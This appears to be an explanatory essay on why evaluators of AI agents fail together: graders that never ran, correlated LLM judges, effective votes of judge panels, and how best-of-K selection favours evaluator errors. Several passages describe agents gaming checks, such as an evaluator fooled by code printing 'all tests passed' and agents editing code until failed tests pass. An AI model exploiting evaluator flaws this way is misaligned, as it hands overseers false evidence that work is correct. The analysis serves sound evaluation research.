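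A company has to decide which requests should lead to a change before it can run a boundary check. This is much less work than writing out the correct final database for every request. The check needs no model and is easy to add to a judge, but it can't replace one.

### Graders that had not run

An evaluator may also produce a verdict without checking the work. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports this problem on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes agents' results on many benchmarks. One of these benchmarks is the airline part of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The airline grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a particular tool or the simulated customer sends a stop signal.

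HAL's general-purpose agent often ended conversations with an ordinary closing message, which did not trigger the grader. The grader ran on only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for an agent written for the benchmark, and HAL recorded the ungraded conversations as failures. On tasks that use the airline's database, the general-purpose agent therefore appeared to score 13 percentage points lower than the other agent. When Liu graded the missing conversations, the general-purpose agent's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared.

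The tie doesn't mean the two are equally capable. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database. The benchmark passes an agent on these tasks as long as the database stays the same, so an agent that did nothing would pass. On tasks that do require a change, the general agent's score rose only from 28% to 33%.

HAL's stored records had another fault, which matters for anyone using transcripts as evidence. To work out the correct result, the grader carried out the correct actions itself, and the software saved them in the same list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list showed a complete correct solution. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers confirmed these errors and a third that doubled some of the reported costs.

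Liu also found that a tool for regrading old tau2-bench conversations misread four files from the telecom part. It rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools, so actions that had originally worked now failed. The scores dropped by 59 to 82 percentage points, but the tool still printed a normal-looking result.

In HAL's case, a missing check counted as a failure, while the release team's tester counted one as a pass. An evaluator should therefore have a third result, "not checked". Liu recommends publishing, next to every accuracy figure, the share of conversations that the grader scored. A reader who saw "30% correct, 51% graded" would know to treat the accuracy figure with caution.

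### Testing the checker

Suppose a share b of all work is bad. A checker raises an alarm on bad work with probability s and on good work with probability f. The overall share of work that triggers an alarm is then

b · s + (1 − b) · f

The number of alarms a checker raises can't show whether it works. Suppose 10% of the work is bad. A perfect checker flags all of the bad work (s = 1) and none of the good work (f = 0), so it raises an alarm on 10% of the work. A checker that picks 10% of the work at random (s = f = 0.1) raises just as many alarms. To measure s, an engineer needs cases known to be bad, and to measure f, cases known to be good.

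A checker needs to be tested on both good and bad cases because a useless one can score perfectly on either kind alone. A checker that never runs and reports a pass by default gets every good case right, and one that rejects everything catches every bad case. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy caught all 11 forbidden changes, but its false alarms could be counted only on the 55 correct conversations.

The safeguards in Im's study show what can happen without known-good cases. In some runs, a verifier model checked each proposed database change before the agent could make it. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and adding the safeguards did not significantly reduce that rate. In one conversation, the verifier rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status started at character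 950 of a tool's output, but the verifier received only the first 800 characters of each message. Im did not measure how much of the poor result this truncation explains.

A known-good case would have exposed the defect only if its tool output had been as long as it is in real use. Test cases should therefore go through the same steps as ordinary work and be similar in length and format. Engineers should rerun them after every change to the checker. Liu was able to trace the telecom fault because a similar file, which the regrading tool read correctly, kept its original score.

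A few successes are also weak evidence that a checker is reliable. A checker that catches 11 out of 11 bad cases could still have a miss rate as high as 24%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% requires catching about 60 bad cases in a row.

The release team could begin by testing its checks on a correct change, a change with the date error, and an empty test folder. The checks should pass the first, fail the second, and report the third as not checked.

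### Who is responsible for checking

Even a good check does nothing if every agent assumes another will run it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. To test whether it affects agents, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

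In one task, the agents built a program that selects which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets on the test data, so the agents had to choose a balance between them. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation in the second.

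The table gives the average change in the safety score compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Setup | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with a named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

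Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to edit any file, worked well on the sepsis task but barely helped on the news task, where the team also needed the specification.

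Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts to find out why. In the sepsis task, teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix those they found. Controlling for these three behaviors shrinks the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4. Other things being equal, runs in which an agent found harm scored 18 points lower, and runs with an attempted fix scored 36 points higher. This fits the earlier result that detecting errors without blocking them achieves little.

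The explanation is less certain than the effect of the setups, because the researchers assigned the setups but only observed the behaviors. Sonnet also had access to each run's outcome when it labeled the transcripts, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviors explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant.

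The size of the gap was also hard to predict. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored 59 points below the single agent on sepsis but only 3 points below on news. A good result for one agent, or for a team on another task, therefore does not reliably predict how a new team will behave.

For the release team, these results favor making one agent responsible for whether customers get the right reminders. It would need access to the production package list and the power to stop a release. Its duties should also be written down, since the lead and the specification worked best together. However, if this agent runs on the same model as the coders, it may overlook the same mistakes they do.

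## Why a shared evaluator makes agents fail together

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) gave 41 kinds of power-engineering task to three agents running on different models and used a program to score their answers. One task is to find the faulty section of a power line from customer complaints and readings from fault indicators, which are devices along the line that register when fault current passes them. In one such case, all three agents named the same section, and the program marked all three wrong.

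The agents were right. The program's model of the indicators was off by one position. It treated the indicator at the far end of the faulty section as one that should register the current, but an indicator only registers faults further down the line. The benchmark had a safeguard against errors like this, a reference solver whose answers the evaluator had to accept. However, the solver came from the same function as the evaluator, so both contained the error and the evaluator accepted the solver's answers. The error was discovered only because the agents did not depend on that function.

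Trashchenkov recommends treating a failure that every agent shares as a likely defect in the task or the evaluator, and then inspecting the case. Inspection matters because agents can also make the same mistake, as all three did on a storage-scheduling task where the evaluator was correct. A shared failure is also weaker evidence of a defect on harder tasks, because more of the shared failures are genuine.

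A coder that tests its own work can have the same problem. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if the coder has misread the requirement, its program and tests can agree with each other while both are wrong. The paper adds that having another agent do the testing helps only if that agent does not pick up the misreading, for instance from the coder's code or explanations. The release team's tester picked up its mistake from the plan.

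### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss an error is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Suppose instead that a fifth of each check's misses come from a cause that affects both. That cause makes both checks miss the same 1% of errors. Each check also misses another 4% independently, which adds 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, to the errors that both miss. The total is about 1.2%, nearly five times the rate when all misses are independent.

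A third check of the same kind hardly helps. If the three checks failed independently, they would all miss about 0.01% of errors, but if the shared cause affects the third check too, the figure is still 1.0%. Keeping two checks and halving the fraction of misses due to the shared cause, from a fifth to a tenth, lowers the share of errors that both miss to 0.7%. Safety engineers use this calculation, called the beta-factor model, for backup equipment in nuclear plants.

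When agents share a single evaluator, they can all fail at once on a mistake it doesn't detect, even if they are supposed to back each other up. Sharing doesn't increase the average number of mistakes that get through. Suppose 20 agents all make the same kind of mistake, and an evaluator has a 5% chance of being unable to detect it. With 20 independent evaluators, one mistake gets through on average, and the chance that all 20 do is practically zero. With one shared evaluator, the average is still one, but there is a 95% chance that none gets through and a 5% chance that all 20 do.

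Evaluators can also fail together because they read the same evidence. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of checks that both had to approve an agent's action, such as restarting a job or changing a database. Two different models reading the same data source, which was sometimes out of date, approved 62.9% of unsafe actions. When the second model read an independent source, the pair approved 22.9%. On average, changing the source lowered the rate by 41 percentage points and changing the model lowered it by 11.

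These effect sizes probably don't carry over to other systems, because the models were small, with about 4 billion parameters each, and the researchers decided how often each source went out of date. A further test with financial documents did not reproduce the effect of changing the source. But the main result fits the release team's case, where a tester on a different model would still have installed version 2.

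### Why separately built programs fail on the same inputs

Checks can fail together even if they were developed independently and share no components. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this can happen simply because some inputs are harder than others.

They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random, without letting the first choice affect the second, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

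P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, the square of the average failure rate, is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independent programs would.

For example, suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with a failure rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a failure rate of 41%. The average rate is 5%, as for the two checks above. But two programs fail together on about 1.7% of inputs (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²) instead of 0.25%, and nearly all of those inputs are hard.

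Eckhardt and Lee used this model to study groups of programs that decide by majority vote. In one example, a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Getting the group's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes 17 under the model. Eckhardt and Lee chose the distribution of difficulty without data, so 17 is only an illustration. The model also shows that voting can do harm, because adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on inputs where more than half of all programs fail.

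A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the average of θ² becomes the average of θ₁ × θ₂. Joint failures exceed the rate expected under independence only if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and they can fall below it if one method is strong where the other is weak. Diversity therefore helps if it changes which inputs are hard. Having different people or models use the same approach may not do that.

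### From student programmers to coding agents

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version because a common set might have removed the faults that several versions shared. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million tests and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

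Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 0 degrees, as well as when it is 180. Using programs from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since all the common faults that the researchers had analyzed involved versions from both.

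Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions can be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that they are useless. Their experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents. They used the same specification, five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared across languages and tools, was to compute the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

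Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387 average. Of all possible trios, 68% never failed. The rest failed on about 416 tests on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting removed the failures caused by individual programs' mistakes, but almost none of those caused by the one mistake that many programs shared.

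### Running the same check several times

Some systems run one evaluator repeatedly and accept an answer only if it passes every time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes these repeated checks. Some wrong answers are more likely than others to fool the evaluator. Those that pass the first check tend to be the more convincing ones, so the wrong answers left at each later check are harder to catch.

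In Han's example, half of all answers are correct, and the evaluator accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. If the verdicts were independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five checks would be correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, 95.3% would be correct, so wrong answers would be about 20 times as common among those that pass.

Reliability may also have a ceiling. Suppose half of the answers are wrong, and 5% of the wrong ones fool the evaluator every time. However many checks are run, 5 wrong answers remain for every 100 correct ones, so reliability cannot exceed 95.2%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. If the evaluator also sometimes rejects correct answers, extra checks can lower reliability, because they may remove correct answers faster than wrong ones.

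### How many votes a panel is worth

Many systems use a panel of judges and average their scores. Suppose there are J judges, and the error in each judge's score has variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always make the same error.

The variance of the average is 1/J² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so

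Var(average error) = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the judges were independent, the variance would be σ²/J. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the actual panel is therefore

effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

For five judges with ρ = 0.4, the variance of the average is 0.52σ² and the panel is worth 5/2.6, or 1.92, independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 votes. Real panels can be about this correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

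*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives the exact reduction in variance only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. The formula also depends only on correlations between pairs of judges, which do not determine how often all the judges are wrong at once.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the judges' scores alone are not enough to determine how much error the judges share. Doing so also requires outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors.

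In the proof, each judge's score is the sum of the answer's true quality, a fixed offset for that judge on that task, and an error. Let h be any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. If we add h to each answer's true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, every score stays the same. The scores therefore fit the original and the changed values equally well, although the shared error differs between them.

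For example, suppose every judge gives draft A a 9 and draft B a 7. Those scores may be correct, or A may deserve a 7 and B a 9, with every judge overrating A by 2 and underrating B by 2. Adding a hundred judges with the same bias wouldn't help to tell which is true, and neither would a more sophisticated way of combining the scores, because the scores are the same in both cases.

Disagreement among the judges measures something else. If their offsets are equal, the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's average is

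σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With five judges and ρ = 0.4, the disagreement is 0.48σ² and the variance of the average error is 0.52σ². The two always add up to σ². If ρ rises to 0.9 and σ stays the same, disagreement falls to 0.08σ² and the variance of the average error rises to 0.92σ², so the panel looks more certain even though its average is less reliable.

This makes agreement weak evidence of correctness, though not worthless. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They were right on 90.9% of those, while the majority vote was right on 72.0% of all the questions. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous.

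A system that counts agreement also needs to track where each report came from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated 16 reports based on between one and 16 independent pieces of evidence. A method that treated every report as independent was overconfident unless there were nearly as many independent pieces of evidence as reports. In the release team, the coders, the tester and the release agent all accept version 2 on the basis of the same note.

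For the same reason, a system can't measure its own error rate with the evaluator that it uses to accept work. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes a system in which a cheap model answered school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini checked the answers. A stronger model replaced the rejected answers, and the system trained the cheap model on these replacements. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% when measured by the checking model, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the known solutions. The training was making the cheap model worse, and the system's own figures didn't show it. The study used older models and a single training run, so the exact path of the error rate is uncertain, but the gap is much too large for these limitations to explain.

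### How selection favors the evaluator's mistakes

Agents often make several attempts at a task and keep the one with the best score. An attempt can win because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so choosing the winner also selects for the evaluator's mistakes.

In an extreme case, the release team's coder might write four versions of the date handling and submit whichever passes the most tests. The test machine runs version 2 of the library, so code that reads dates correctly in production may fail there, while code that will misread them passes. The more versions the coder tries, the more likely it is to find one that passes the tests but misreads dates in production.

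Afrin and Shihab calculated how far this can go. Suppose an agent makes K attempts and keeps the one with the highest average score from the panel. Let z be the panel's average error on an attempt, and v its variance. The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among all K attempts. For any positive number λ, the expected value of that largest error satisfies

E[max z] ≤ (1/λ) · log(sum of E[exp(λz)] over the K attempts) ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

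The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error is one of the terms in the sum, so it can't exceed the total. The second assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v · log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. If the panel has a constant offset on the task, the offset is added to this figure. It doesn't affect which attempt wins.

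With 16 attempts, the limits are as follows.

| Panel | Variance of the average error | Effective votes | Limit on expected overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 1.00σ² | 1 | 2.35σ |
| Five judges, ρ = 0.4 | 0.52σ² | 1.92 | 1.70σ |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.4 | 0.40σ² | 2.5 | 1.49σ |
| Five independent judges | 0.20σ² | 5 | 1.05σ |

Five independent judges do better than any number of judges with a correlation of 0.4. The limit grows slowly with the number of attempts. For the five correlated judges, it rises from 1.70σ at 16 attempts to 2.40σ at 256.

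The quality lost by choosing the wrong attempt also has a limit. The winner can be worse than the best attempt only if its error exceeds the best attempt's error by at least the difference in quality. The expected loss is therefore at most the expected gap between the largest and smallest errors, which gives a limit twice the first, or 3.40σ for the five correlated judges.

Both limits are worst cases, and the typical result can be much better. Suppose the panel's errors and the true quality of the attempts follow independent normal distributions, and that quality and a single judge's error both have standard deviation σ. With 16 attempts and the same five judges, the winning score is on average about 0.74σ too high. On average, the winner is 1.43σ better than a typical attempt, while the best attempt is 1.77σ better. Selection is still well worth doing in this case, but the agent loses about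 a fifth of the possible gain.

### What the search limit assumes

The normal-distribution assumption is the easiest to violate. Suppose an evaluator gives full marks to any program that prints "all tests passed". Very few random attempts may exploit that flaw, but one is enough to win. The variance 0.52σ² also assumes that the judges' scores are on a common scale and that their errors have equal variances.

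*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined groups of eight attempts at the same problem, as used in one method of training language models, and found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within a group. This correlation should limit the damage from selection, since an error that affects all the attempts equally doesn't change which one is selected.

Agents can also use earlier scores to write their next attempt, but the limit then holds only if the evaluator's errors on the new attempts still average zero and large errors remain rare. An agent that learns what the evaluator overrates breaks this condition. A coding agent that reads the failed tests and edits its code until they pass is learning this, whether or not it intends to exploit the evaluator.

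More capable agents can be harder to check, even when they don't deliberately exploit the evaluator. Rajput and colleagues used the same model to check answers from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. The larger model presumably made fewer mistakes overall, but its mistakes were more convincing.

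Afrin and Shihab also tested selection with real judges on school mathematics problems. A small model made 32 attempts at each of 120 problems, and at least one attempt was correct on 37% of them. A panel of five judges chose a correct attempt on only 10% of the problems, though picking at random would have succeeded on only about 3%. Averaged over the possible panels, five judges chose a correct attempt 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining their scores was clearly better than a plain average. Because the model making the attempts was so weak, these percentages are poor evidence about current agents.

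### When one evaluator is worth the risk

Sharing an evaluator still has advantages, mainly consistency. Judges differ in how strict they are, so if each agent has its own judge, a higher score may only reflect a more lenient one. When one evaluator ranks every attempt at a task, being equally strict or lenient on all of them doesn't change the ranking. Trashchenkov could compare tools as well as models because one program scored all the answers. For example, the model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 with one coding tool and 0.44 with another. If different judges had scored the two, the gap would be hard to interpret.

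A faulty evaluator can still be good enough for ranking agents. The error in the power benchmark made all three agents fail the same case, so it lowered their scores without changing their order. The same error would matter much more if a utility used the program to decide where to send a repair crew.

Cost is another reason to use a single judge. Nine judges cost roughly nine times as much as one, and in Kohli's tests the best single judge did about as well as the panel on one language task (71.8% against 72.0%) and better on two others (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). But a company can only identify the best judge if it has some answers it knows are correct, and the best judge doesn't always match the panel. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers labels for online shopping products, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 votes but still did better than every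 individual judge.

Another option is to spend the money on one stronger evaluator, but it can also reject correct answers. On difficult mathematics problems, Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of wrong answers, while two stronger models accepted between 5% and 9%. However, one of the stronger models, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. Each rejection sends the problem to an expensive model, so frequent rejections take away much of the saving from using a cheap one.

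Whether shared misses are a problem also depends on how many agents must fail before the system does. In the earlier example with 20 agents, 20 independent evaluators would let at least one mistake through 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a shared evaluator. If a single bad release can cause serious harm, the shared evaluator is safer. If the agents are backups for each other, and the system fails only when they all do, separate evaluators are much safer. Real evaluators are partly correlated, so the difference would be smaller in both cases.

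A shared evaluator is therefore most suitable for comparing agents, for work that is easy to correct later, and for cases where one failure is as bad as many. The risk is greatest when agents make many attempts or train against the evaluator's scores, and those scores are also the only evidence that the work is good. In the release team, both coders can use the same tester while they work, since their halves of the change have to fit together. The decision to release should depend on a check that uses data from production and that the coders have not been working to satisfy.

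## How far different language models fail on the same cases

To make the release team's checks more independent, its engineers might run the tester on a different company's model. This could catch mistakes that come from the coders' model, such as an error about what a library function does, though it would not correct the shared plan. The second model can only catch a mistake it doesn't also make, and measurements since 2025 suggest that different models often make the same ones. A different model is a better check than a second run of the same one, but it is far from independent.

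### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly through stored answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

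Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated people would choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking predicts. Comparing pairs of models on the same questions is therefore more informative than comparing them with random picking. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after accounting for accuracy and other features. On Helm, the difference was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 points more often.

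Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the accuracy effect. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and this measure counts their agreement as a shared error.

Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

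Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. The expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies would pick the same option if their wrong answers were spread evenly across the incorrect options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Independent models would both be right on 64% and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28.

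Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity (κ) was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Most of the evidence in both studies comes from models of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generation or earlier, so it's unclear whether the trend has continued in newer models.

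### Judges that favor answers like their own

Earlier studies cited by Goel and colleagues found that language models overrate their own outputs. A common remedy is to use a judge from outside the models being compared. To test whether this is enough, Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

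All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, but some of it is legitimate, because a good judge resembles other good models, which deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

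Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they graded models against the answers of another model, the judge. This method marks a wrong answer as right if the judge made the same mistake. It inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's company. It scored more accurate models too low, because it marks their correct answers wrong when the judge's answer is wrong. A tester weaker than the coders might likewise reject good code.

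These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. Still, a shared belief seems a likely cause. A judge with a false belief will pass any answer based on it, so hiding which model wrote the answer would not remove this favoritism.

### Nine judges worth two votes

A panel should help if its members fail on different cases. Kohli's nine judges were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They decided whether the second sentence in each of the 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common label among 100 people.

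The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs and averaged 0.391. Under the effective-votes formula, the nine-judge panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of sentences, and nine other judges might give a different result.

All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 (5.1%). If judges with the same error rates made independent errors, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual tendencies but independent errors. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel.

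Nothing that Kohli changed about the panel helped much:

- Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the panel worth 2.15 to 2.18 votes.
- Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The panel fell to 1.94 votes and its accuracy to 69.2%.
- Keeping only the best judge from each company left seven judges worth 1.93 votes. The most accurate judges tended to fail on the same items.
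- Removing a judge raised accuracy in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating their reliability from how they agreed, closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel on any task.

The result was similar on two other sets of language questions (2.35 and 2.48 votes) and on a test where judges chose the better of two responses (1.99 votes). The best judge did better than the panel on that last test (95.5% against 92.7%), as happened on two of the language tasks.

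Simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three language tasks. This comparison favors people because Kohli drew each person's label separately from the pooled results, so the simulation leaves out any habit that a group of annotators shared across items.

The figure of 2.18 was measured on one group of models doing one task, and two of those models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since been replaced. Designers of other panels therefore can't assume the same value.

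### Larger panels and scored answers

The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were seven models from different companies, each run with three prompts. They checked whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as "color: silver". Their majority vote was right on 95.2% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

The correlation between errors averaged 0.36. It was 0.53 between two prompts on the same model and 0.34 between models from different companies. At a correlation of 0.34, seven judges with one prompt each would be worth 2.3 independent votes, and adding the other 14 judges raises the total only to 2.6. With three judges, using three models with one prompt was more accurate on average (91.8%) than using one model with three prompts (89.9%).

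The comparison with the best judge favors the panel somewhat. People checked a label only when the panel's majority disagreed with the program that had generated it. The other 88.9% of reference labels stood because the panel agreed with them, so the panel was automatically scored as right on those products. An audit suggests that about 2% of all the labels are wrong but went unchecked because the panel agreed with them. The best judge would have to be right on roughly three quarters of these for the panel's lead to disappear, which seems unlikely. The models, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

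Correlations can look even higher when judges give scores instead of verdicts. In *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), 13 open-weight models scored responses from three datasets. The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on the third, UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 wrote the reference scores. These figures measure correlation between the scores themselves, not between the judges' errors. Two perfect judges would have a correlation of 1, because both would give good responses high scores and bad responses low ones.

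Acharya and colleagues link the 0.71 correlation to GPT-4's role, but the correlation between two judges' scores doesn't involve the reference scores. A wider range of quality among the responses could also produce it. They also measured whether two judges tended to score close to the reference on the same responses, which is closer to a measure of shared error. That correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53, with no clear difference between UltraFeedback and the other dataset tested. At that level, three judges are worth about 1.5 independent votes.

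They also propose replacing the average of the judges' scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. When they replaced 30% of the scores with extreme values, one three-judge panel's error was about 19% smaller with the geometric median than with the average. But they corrupted each judge's scores separately. The method protects against large errors by one judge but can't correct an error that most of the panel shares.

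### How much a second model adds

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between using different models and repeating the same one. On the same questions, errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from one model and 0.42 across six different models of similar accuracy. The table lists this result with other measurements of how often models are wrong on the same cases.

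| Study | More similar pair | Error correlation | Less similar pair | Error correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen | One model, repeated answers | 0.80 | Different models of similar accuracy | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE* | One model, different prompts | 0.53 | Different companies | 0.34 |
| Kohli | One company, different models | 0.44 | Different companies | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | One company, different models | 0.53 | Different companies | 0.46 |
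| Chen, harder questions | One company, different models | 0.40 | Different companies | 0.38 |

Using a different model reduces shared failures considerably, but choosing one from another company adds little further benefit. In each of Kohli's three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies.

To see what this means for a pair of checks, suppose that each misses a share p of errors and that the correlation between their misses is ρ. Both miss the same error with probability

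p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If p is 5%, this gives the earlier figure of 0.25% for independent checks. With a correlation of 0.80, both checks miss about 4%, so the second adds little. With a correlation of 0.42, both miss 2.2%. Changing the model therefore nearly halves the errors that get through, but still leaves about nine times as many as independent checks would. These figures are only a rough guide, since the models in Chen's test were wrong much more than 5% of the time and correlations can change with the error rate.

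The benefit in accuracy was smaller. A majority vote of three different models beat a vote of three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average, with a range of 1.0 to 5.0 points depending on how Chen split the samples. This advantage required models of similar quality. Across all 455 possible trios from a mixed pool of 15 models, the majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on harder questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

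### Ambiguous items and wrong labels

Some of this correlation may come from the test rather than the models. If a question has no clear answer, or the reference label is wrong, good judges can all be marked wrong on the same item. This is a particular concern with Kohli's data, since at least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 items.

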